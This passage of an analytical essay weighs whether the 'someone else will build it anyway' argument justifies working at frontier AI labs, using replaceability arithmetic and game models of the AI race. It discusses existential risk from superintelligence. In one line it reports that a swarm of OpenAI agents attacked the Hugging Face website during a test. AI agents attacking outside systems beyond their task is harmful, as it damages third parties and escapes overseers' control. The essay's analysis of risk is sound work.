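# Game-theoretic pragmatism as a reason to join an AI lab, and whether it holds up

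## The argument and its five premises

Game-theoretic pragmatism, or "the pragmatic argument" for short, is the view that a person should work on a dangerous technology because someone less careful would otherwise do it. The full name is rare and has no known author. The reasoning is much more common, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), where some people help build advanced systems even though they think such systems could kill everyone.

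The jobs at issue are mostly at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their staff do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Others do safety work, which is meant to make the systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some work can fall into both categories. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a funder, where he had worked on AI risk since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. A steadier character presumably makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

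People who worry about AI mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger successors, perhaps faster than people can check them.

### What the builders say about the risk

People in the industry express their worry as a "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are rough. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

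Guesses about the risk of catastrophe from inside the labs are high. At a September 2025 event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, guessed in a 2025 interview quoted on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page that the future was 80% or 90% likely to be "awesome" and perhaps 10% likely to resemble the Terminator films. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. In a September 2026 post, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The writer Cal Newport quotes that post alongside one by another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior staff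 are generally more concerned.

Outsiders give similar estimates, so these numbers don't come only from people with a commercial interest. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Prominent dissenters include Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company. He thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear war.

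For comparison, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk is 10,000 times higher than that limit, and it is a risk to the whole human species. Yet the people who give these estimates continue to build AI. Three statements show how they explain this.

Musk had warned for years that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet for that reason, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and would "rather be a participant". In an interview that December, covered in eWeek's *Elon Musk's 'AI Nightmares'* (2025), he said he would certainly slow AI down if he could, but he couldn't. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing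 the technology "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast".

### The five premises

None of these remarks is a complete argument. To get from "it's happening anyway" to "I should help", a person has to hold five things:

1. Others will build the technology whether or not I take part.
2. If I decline, someone less careful takes my place.
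3. My care reduces the risk by more than my work adds to it.
4. I could not do more good outside.
5. No moral rule forbids the work.

Musk's remark about spectators, like many statements of the argument, contains only premise 1. That premise supports very little on its own. Even if a disaster will happen regardless, it does not follow that anyone should help bring it about.

Premises 1 to 3 are about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Premises 1 and 3 also depend on each other. If others would do the same work at exactly the same speed, a person's work adds nothing to the risk, and even a little extra care is a net gain. But Amodei wrote "nearly as fast", so a careful participant may still speed up the race. Premise 3 is true only if the care does more good than the added speed does harm.

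Premise 2 requires that the person or company that would replace me be worse than I am, but people often support it only by arguing that they themselves are careful. Fortune (2026) describes the labs as reasoning from the same premise. Each wants to get there first because it believes that no rival will act as responsibly as it will, but these beliefs cannot all be true.

For a company, premise 3 depends on what its caution achieves. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique, CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which is a real counterfactual benefit. But CA23 also expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead over its rivals to use for alignment research. If that estimate is right, most of the benefit of a careful lab would have to come from its influence on other labs, since a few weeks is not long to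 work on a problem that, according to Hubinger, no one has a plan to solve.

Premise 4 is easy to skip, because someone with a job offer usually compares the job with doing nothing. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compared building a safer machine first with trying to prevent the dangerous one from existing at all, and thought the second at least deserved consideration. There is some reason to expect people to underrate this second option. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, distinguishes an inside game, in which people build trust with the labs and look for compromises, from an outside game of public pressure. He thinks that money, status and mentoring all draw safety researchers toward the inside game. His evidence is mostly his own observation of the field, but it includes the concrete claim that the largest funder in the area has never directly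 paid for advocacy of a pause.

The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* comes close to denying premise 5 outright. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the other four and still refuse the job, just as a doctor might refuse to assist at a torture session that will go ahead regardless.

The "game-theoretic" part of the name comes from premise 1. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player, and a best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) illustrates best replies with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to inform on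 the other. If the other suspect informs, informing gives a payoff of 1 and silence gives 0, so informing is the best reply, although each would get 3 if both stayed silent. The pragmatic argument likewise takes the others' decision to build as given and concludes that joining them is the best reply. This inference depends on the assumption that the others' decision really is fixed.

### The employee, the company and the country

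Who "someone else" is in "someone else will do it" depends on the speaker. A 2023 essay in Time observed that the "we" who must sprint ahead usually means researchers in the West, but sometimes means those in one particular lab. People use the argument at three levels. An engineer says another engineer would take the job. A chief executive says another lab would train the model. An official, or a chief executive talking to officials, says China would.

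Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training new models, attacked the employee's version of the argument when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He asked his fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions (quoted in a second Fortune article, 2026). His experience also bears on premise 2. According to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026), he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but came to think that neither company was acting responsibly.

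The argument can be sound at one level, such as the individual applicant, without being sound at the next, such as the lab. If a lab has fifty qualified applicants for one engineering post, the work gets done whoever it hires, so premise 1 holds for every applicant. The premise may still be false for the lab, because few companies can train models at the frontier. If one of them shut down, its thousands of staff and its computers would leave the race, at least for a while.

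The step from the case for the company to the case for the employee also fails. Even if the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, an engineer with an offer from Anthropic still has to believe that the next candidate would be less careful, and a lab known for safety tends to attract careful candidates. So the stronger the case for the company, the weaker premise 2 probably is for an applicant. At a reckless lab the next candidate may well be less careful, but the case for the company no longer holds, and a junior engineer's caution could be overruled by managers who do not share it.

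People most often confuse the race between countries with the race between companies when they cite China. Amodei argued in his January essay that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. If so, the democracies have a reason to keep some lead, but one lab could hold it, so this doesn't justify three American labs racing each other. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would take over its customers long before any Chinese lab did. Amodei treated the two races separately in that essay. He proposed to hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips, and to deal with the race among companies in democracies through common standards and regulation.

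The premise about China is also in dispute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. Even if they are right, a single company can still truthfully say that a rival would carry on, until some agreement exists. An agreement with real enforcement would make premise 1 false for the companies and their engineers, because the law would stop the rival lab and the other applicant too.

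Amodei has since moved part of the way toward that position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test. His plan has three steps. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices. The second needs coordination among companies in democracies, probably with government help, and the third needs coordination with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. So he still holds that someone will build the technology, but he no longer treats the speed of its development as fixed, and premise 3 depends mostly on that speed.

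### The altruistic version and the selfish one

All five premises belong to an altruistic argument about making the world safer. A selfish version requires much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An OpenAI researcher who sees the danger may reason that OpenAI, or failing that Google, will probably destroy the world with or without them, so they may as well join and earn a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime, and perhaps gain power and fame if everyone survives.

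Suppose, for illustration, that one engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. A selfish engineer counts only a one-in-a-million chance of their own death, which many people would accept for a good salary. An altruistic engineer counts that chance for about eight billion people, which comes to 8,000 deaths on average. The altruistic version of the argument needs all of premises 2 to 4, which the selfish version can ignore, and the safety benefit of joining must outweigh those 8,000 deaths.

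Musk's remarks do not fit either version well, because they sound more like curiosity than greed or duty. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either version explains most of the behaviour. They think the selfish version is partly true but overstated, and they point out that people weren't making the altruistic argument about China when OpenAI began. They put more weight on ordinary human failings. People in the field have grown used to casually discussing double-digit odds of disaster. Optimists are more likely to become founders, and the people who took the danger most seriously did not start AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect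 that many who say AI could end the world have never felt that belief the way they feel the need to look for traffic before crossing a road. Their account deserves some weight because they know many of the people involved, but they acknowledge that much of it is a guess.

Other observers give the argument a larger role. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the labs' motives, along with money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. According to Alexander's history of Amodei, in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already worrying in public about an arms race and hoping to get the labs to cooperate. This is good evidence that his fear was sincere, but weaker evidence about why he later founded a company that races.

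Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a way to test the stated motive. Someone who builds only because others will should be eager for a way to stop everyone at once, and should at least raise the subject of a treaty. Writing in mid-2025, they saw little sign of that, but there has been more since. In July 2026 over 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pachocki has also written that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Thompson, who had spent weeks talking to people in the industry, noted that most of the signatories then went back to work and built more powerful AI. This doesn't show which motive they had, since someone who sincerely held premise 1 would keep building until an agreement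 was in place, and so would someone who was in it for the money.

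## Work out what would change if you refused the job

Whatever a person's motive, premises 2 and 3 depend on how hiring works. Someone deciding whether to take a lab job needs to know whether the lab would fill the post anyway, and whether the other hire would do more or less harm than they would. Replaceability is the degree to which another person would do the same work if the applicant declined. It varies a lot between posts, but an applicant can estimate it at least roughly.

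### Ten lives or one

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a graduate called Sophie who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie declined, somebody else would take the post and might save nine. In that case, her taking the job saves one extra life a week.

MacAskill then did the same subtraction for harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to give away much of her salary. The company's emissions hurt people, but they would also hurt people if another engineer had her job. As long as she does no more harm than that engineer would have, nobody is worse off for her choice, and the people her donations reach are better off. MacAskill thought she might even do less harm, since she cares about emissions and the typical petroleum engineer does not. His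 real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have.

The pragmatic argument applies this reasoning to AI, usually without the donations. It then depends entirely on Sophie doing no more harm than her replacement, and MacAskill's own charity example gives a reason to doubt that. He assumed that a good employer picks the best candidate, so the runner-up would do a little less good. By the same logic, the runner-up for a harmful job would do a little less harm. A better AI researcher, for example, makes models stronger sooner. Schindler avoided this problem by working badly on purpose, but a researcher at a frontier lab could not do that for long without getting fired.

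### What happens to the empty post

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, has since backed away from the simple version of the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), his co-founder Benjamin Todd admitted that the charity had sometimes used the argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised for the charity being slow to clarify its views, which he feared had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations. Todd still accepted that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but he objected that nobody knows how much smaller, and that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

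He gave several reasons why the discount might be small. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. Even if it does, the next candidate is often a much worse fit than the top one, since organisations commonly say they struggle to hire.

Refusing a job can also delay the lab's work, since the post might stay empty for six months before someone else fills it. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research, former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo writes that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting over a year before it became mainstream. In this technique, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ngo's understanding is that she didn't publicise it widely because she feared speeding up AI. It spread anyway, so her silence delayed it at most, and most job refusals probably also cause no more than a delay.

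It is hardest to trace where the other candidate goes. If you take a job at OpenAI, the runner-up may join Google DeepMind and displace a third person there, who displaces a fourth elsewhere. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) called this the iteration effect. The chain stops when somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. If it usually stops at an empty post in another AI company, your joining adds about one researcher to the industry, even though OpenAI would have filled its own vacancy without you.

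ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and that roughly 30 of them joined a single rival, Tencent. These people chose to leave, so they may differ from candidates who lose out on a job, but those candidates probably stay in AI too.

80,000 Hours' current advice on lab jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), says the replaceability argument "isn't that strong", because a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, and because replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. A precise model is hard to build, but a rough calculation can at least show which facts an applicant should try to find out.

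### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you would produce 1.2 units of capabilities work and your replacement would produce 1.0. Each unit adds 10 points of risk, on an arbitrary scale. Your care on the job would remove 3 points, and your replacement's would remove 1.

- If you join, the risk rises by 1.2 × 10 − 3 = 9 points.
- If you refuse and the replacement joins, it rises by 1.0 × 10 − 1 = 9 points.

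Joining makes no net difference, because your extra productivity exactly cancels your extra care. But if there were a 30% chance that the post would stay empty without you, refusing would lead to an average rise of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points, so joining would add 2.7 points.

In general, if each unit of work adds *r* points and the chance of an empty post is *p*:

effect of joining = *r* × (your output − their output) − (your care − their care) + *p* × (*r* × their output − their care)

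The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time. A plus sign means that joining makes the world more dangerous.

| Change to the example | Post certain to be filled | 30% chance it stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2.7 |
| You are no more productive than the replacement | −2 | +0.7 |
| You are no more careful than the replacement | +2 | +4.7 |
| Your care removes 6 points instead of 3 | −3 | −0.3 |
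| Each unit of work adds 5 points instead of 10 | −1 | +0.2 |
| The displaced candidate has a 50% chance of filling an otherwise empty post at a rival lab | +4.5 | +5.85 |

The chance that the post would stay empty affects the result most. If that chance is 30%, joining helps only if your care removes more than 5.7 points, nearly six times as much as the replacement's. A slow hire has a similar effect. If the post would stand empty for the first six months of a two-year job, joining adds 2.25 points. The last row also matters, because the plain version of the example leaves out the possibility that the displaced candidate works on AI again. The table also assumes you would do nothing useful if you refused. If you would do outside work that removes 2 points, every figure rises by 2.

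Small risks are still worth counting when the possible harm is this large. If a point is a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction, each unit of work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, as for the engineer in the previous section. At that rate, 2.7 points come to about 2,160 deaths on average.

The same caution applies to the argument that one more researcher is too small a share of the field to matter. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person was an increase of 1 in 6,000. But if the field creates a 10% chance of extinction and everyone contributes equally, each person's share is about 130,000 expected deaths. The field has grown since, and contributions are nowhere near equal, but even a tenth of that figure is 13,000 deaths. The expert was weighing this share against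 the safety work a person could do later with the skills they had gained, which is a better argument than the small share alone. 80,000 Hours is still wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

### Replaceable in output but not in care

The pragmatic argument depends on the worker being easy to replace as an engineer but hard to replace as a careful person. Both can be true if a lab has many able engineers applying and few of them think about extinction. But the experience that makes someone's judgement about safety valuable often makes them a productive engineer too, and therefore harder to replace.

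Pay is the most visible evidence of how hard people are to replace. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that the company's cost per employee is over $100,000 a month. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that labs are short of talent. If it is right, a lab would struggle to replace someone who refused the job.

Ning Mingliang (2026), in a Chinese essay on who sets the price of AI talent, interprets the salaries differently. In 2025 there were reports that Meta had offered researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, which a Meta spokesman disputed. Ning argues that a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival got the person, and that the premium goes to people working on whichever stage is the current bottleneck. A researcher can therefore lose the premium when the bottleneck moves, even if they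 are as good as before. On this view, a huge salary is evidence that the job is important and that rivals want the same people, but not that the second-best candidate is much worse.

Ning's figures on turnover are more informative than the salaries. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so it evidently replaces people all the time. But Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, and a company growing that fast may be hiring everyone who meets its standard rather than choosing one person for each post. If so, a refusal would leave it one researcher short. In the worked example, the chance of an empty post would then be close to 100%, and joining would add close to 9 points. Todd suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. An applicant could also ask whether the team has a fixed number of posts.

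Scarcity also depends on seniority. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's Chinese report on the contest for AI talent estimates that about 200 people in China can lead a large-scale pretraining run, the main and most expensive stage of building a model. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, says that people who can open up new directions are always scarce, but that even the top 100 in foundation models now exceed demand. He also says, in ifeng's Chinese report on 100-million-yuan salaries (2026), that some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading labs cannot get an interview.

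A single senior hire can change a company's direction. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety-minded researcher, arrived from OpenAI and told his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Ngo credits him with consolidating DeepMind's push to build such models. DeepMind would surely have made that push at some point, at the latest after ChatGPT's success, so Irving probably brought it forward. But an ordinary replacement would not have brought the same knowledge of what OpenAI was doing.

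So the pragmatic argument fits junior applicants best, because a lab can easily hire someone else, but their caution has the least effect on what the lab does. Senior people's caution might have more effect, but the argument fits them less well because a lab would struggle to replace them.

As AI systems take over coding and experiments, an unfilled post hurts a lab less, so refusing the job achieves less. But each engineer also makes fewer decisions, so a careful engineer can do less by taking it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Wei expects AI to widen the gap in economic value between the best people and everyone else,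 so the few who direct the research may stay hard to replace for longer.

### Which job it is

The reasoning so far applies to capabilities work, where more output means more risk. In a job that reduces risk, such as security, being much better than the next candidate is a reason to accept, whereas in capabilities work it is a reason to refuse. Leaving a security post unfilled also leaves more risk in place.

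Security is the clearest case. Security staff protect, among other things, a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is beneficial however responsible the company is. It also recommends some safety research and some policy work, such as designing the rules a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. A drawback of policy work is that staff help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors.

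80,000 Hours thinks that, among capabilities jobs, work on training ever larger models speeds up progress the most. It thinks fine-tuning finished models or building applications matters less, although better products attract investment that pays for the next model.

80,000 Hours has become stricter about everything else. In 2023 it guessed that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful, and it named marketing, commercialisation and fundraising among the jobs to be careful about. Since its 2024 update, it has held that the vast majority of lab jobs, including sales, human resources and operations, mainly speed the company up, and it advises people to avoid them unless they trust the leadership. Between the two versions, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, citing a lack of support.

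For many support jobs, the pragmatic argument gives little reason to accept or refuse. A lab can quickly hire another competent recruiter or IT engineer, and even a careful recruiter has few chances to make a model safer. At most, the argument shows that taking such a job does little extra harm, which isn't a good enough reason for someone who wants to reduce the risk to take it.

People can also end up in a different job from the one they applied for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

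### Whether safety work speeds up the labs

Safety research is a less clear case than security, mainly because it can do more than make models safer. Ngo argues that much of it has also made them more powerful and easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without the training.

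Other projects had similar results. Several alignment-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly because they thought being able to look things up would make a model more honest. A researcher close to that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving led a project called Sparrow, which used RLHF to improve a chatbot's alignment and became important for Gemini, the company's main model. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

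Ngo's discussion of ChatGPT also bears directly on premise 2. He expects that the team behind it justified the launch by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. But he writes that the people most likely to do it were researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment and gave the same justification.

He wrote his history with hindsight, and it focuses on the projects that became products. He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. 80,000 Hours agrees that RLHF arguably sped up the field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It adds that slower progress now could mean faster progress later, if computing power accumulates in the meantime and developers then use it all at once. Ngo replies that people have used this "overhang" argument to excuse speeding up almost every input to AI, which leaves little to slow progress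 later.

In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (November 2026), Halberstadt argues that an applicant can ignore most of this dispute. The post is about prosaic alignment, which means aligning current kinds of AI system with fairly ordinary machine-learning methods. Halberstadt accepts that such work might do more harm than good, and that an independent researcher should consider this when choosing a topic. But plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so Halberstadt expects that if you decline, someone just as good who doesn't care about existential risk will take the job. Halberstadt thinks it is better for the job to go to someone who will pursue research that might work on a superintelligence than to someone who will patch the current model's faults.

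Joining can be the better choice even if your work does slight harm, because your replacement might do more. Suppose a year of alignment work adds 6 points of risk by helping the lab sell its models, whoever does it. Your research removes 5 points, while your replacement's patching would remove 2. Risk would rise by 1 point if you joined and by 4 if your replacement did, so joining is better by 3 points. Refusing would be better only if the chance of the post staying empty exceeded 75%. If alignment work instead reduces risk on balance, an empty post is worse than a filled one, which strengthens the case for joining.

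These figures depend on the lab letting you choose your research, and Ngo's history gives some reason to doubt that choosing well is enough. The people who joined WebGPT for the sake of honesty cared about alignment, but their work still fed into ChatGPT.

A commenter called RationalElf raised another problem under Halberstadt's post. If someone else would do the job just as well, concerned people can work elsewhere without worrying that alignment teams will lack talent. RationalElf doubts that premise, and has the impression that alignment jobs at top labs sometimes stay unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be equally talented but would work on whatever helps the current model "get out the door". Halberstadt is again describing a worker whose output could be replaced but whose care could not.

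Halberstadt asks in a footnote whether the same argument would justify capabilities work, and admits to having no black-and-white answer. The formula above suggests an answer that depends on how much risk each unit of work adds on balance. If it adds little, as Halberstadt thinks is true of alignment research, being modestly more careful than your replacement is enough to favor joining. If it adds a lot, the result depends mostly on which of you is more productive and whether the post would stay empty if you refused, and both tend to count against joining.

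Halberstadt's advice is also aimed at people whose alternative, like Halberstadt's own, is an ordinary software job. Halberstadt tells those who could do theoretical alignment work outside the labs to do that instead. There are now more alignment jobs outside the labs. Import AI (2026) describes Sequent, a new alignment organisation that aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and calls the approach of most frontier labs "essentially reactive". RationalElf thinks that METR, which tests what AI models can do, and the advocacy group Encode probably reduce more risk per person than most labs' alignment teams. Both are short of people, and RationalElf expects that only someone who cares about existential risk can fill their jobs. For an applicant with offers from both a lab and one of these two groups, the job outside the lab may be more likely to stay empty if refused.

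## Work out which game the companies are playing

No rival lab changes its plans over a single hire, so an applicant can treat the other labs' behaviour as fixed. But a company has to account for how its rivals will react. When a careful lab enters or leaves the race, the others may speed up or slow down, and this can matter more than anything the careful lab does itself. So an applicant who takes a job because they think the world is safer with that lab in the race is relying on an assumption about how the other labs react.

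People usually picture the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by building, whatever its rival does. Other games also fit the race, and in some of them a reckless rival is a reason to stop building.

### Three games from one set of numbers

Suppose two companies each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds one, each gets 0. If a company builds it first and keeps control, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If it loses control, both get −90. When both build, each has an even chance of coming first. These payoffs are invented, but they produce three different games depending on the risk of losing control.

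In the first case, the risk is 5% whether one company builds or both do. A company that builds alone gets 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. The tables show your payoffs, and the rival faces the same choice.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 0 | −14 |
| You build | 5 | −4.5 |

Building is better in both columns, so it is your best choice whatever you expect the rival to do. Yet both companies would prefer neither building (0 each) to both building (−4.5 each).

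Now raise the risk to 20%, again for one builder or two.

| Stag hunt | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 0 | −26 |
| You build | −10 | −18 |

In a stag hunt, each company's best reply is to copy its rival. The game is named after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Both companies stopping and both building are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing only its own choice. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race. A careful company that expects a reckless rival should still build, but it has a strong interest in checking whether the rival really is reckless, because it would much rather that both stopped.

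Finally, suppose the risk is 5% with one builder but 20% with two, because competitors cut corners.

| Chicken | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 0 | −14 |
| You build | 5 | −18 |

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The best reply is the opposite of the rival's choice. A careful company that is sure its rival will build should therefore stay out, because its payoff is −14 if it stays out and −18 if it builds. "They'll build it anyway" is thus a reason not to build in this game, though it was a reason to build in the first two. Players in chicken also gain by convincing their rivals that they will never swerve, so a rival's talk of racing to the end may be partly a bluff.

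If the risk is high enough, stopping is your best choice whatever your rival does. Suppose the risk is 20% if one company builds and 30% if two do. If your rival is building, your payoff is −27 if you build too and −26 if you don't, and building alone is still worse for you than nobody building.

### How high the risk has to be

The line between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is easy to derive. Let *p* be the chance that a lone builder loses control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If the rival stops, building gives (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and stopping gives 0. Stopping is therefore the best reply when

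*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

In the example this is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses this threshold against the claim that deterrence can't work for AI unless p(doom) is well above 50%. The claim would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough for deterrence to work. If we accept Amodei's 25% risk of catastrophe, the game is a stag hunt as long as a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good, and most people who take extinction seriously would say it is far worse than that.

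The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a company that builds alone cannot lose. A comment under the essay points out that when the risk is very low, both sides prefer racing to pausing if the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible therefore sees no dilemma.

Because the essay assumes that a second builder adds no risk, building is still the best reply to a rival that builds. The pragmatic argument therefore survives in a weaker form, which favors building unless you are confident enough that the rival will stop. In the stag hunt table, which assumes a 20% risk of losing control, stopping leaves you 10 better off if the rival also stops and 8 worse off if it builds. Stopping is therefore the better choice if you think the chance that the rival will stop is above 8/18, or 44%. At a 40% risk, this threshold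 falls to 17%. The fear of losing does matter in this game, since the threshold at 20% risk would rise to 62% if the loser got −30 instead of −10. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point about countries, arguing that restraint is rational only if a country is confident enough that the other side is also constrained.

There is some evidence that lab leaders see the race as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. Neither had to act on his answer, since nobody was offering such a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm advances its technology until it stops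 for good, and each advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

The result most relevant to the pragmatic argument concerns firms that each suspect their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with probability one. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. So two companies that are both willing to stop can destroy themselves because each wrongly believes the other is reckless. In this model, the frontier labs' distrust of one another could be enough to cause the disaster.

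In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restraint is possible even without much trust. Firms can pause and resume, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has got ahead of safety research. Racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria if it is intermediate, and pacing is the only one if it is high. Under pacing, a leader that has gone too far beyond safety research can pause even while its rival races to catch up, because a firm that is behind adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. Real laggards may be less harmless, since a weaker AI model in careless hands can also do damage. But a company that is ahead and believes the risk is very high cannot assume that competition forces it to continue.

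### When a careful entrant lowers the risk

The payoffs so far are those of companies that want to win. A company that makes the altruistic version of the argument should care about the total chance of catastrophe, whoever causes it.

Suppose a reckless company would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* if nobody challenged it. A careful company enters and wins with probability *q*. Its own risk in a race is *c*. If the rival wins instead, its risk is *r′*, which may be higher than *r* because the rival now has to hurry. The total risk after entry is the average of the two, weighted by each company's chance of winning, so entry makes the world safer only if

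*q*·*c* + (1 − *q*)·*r′* < *r*

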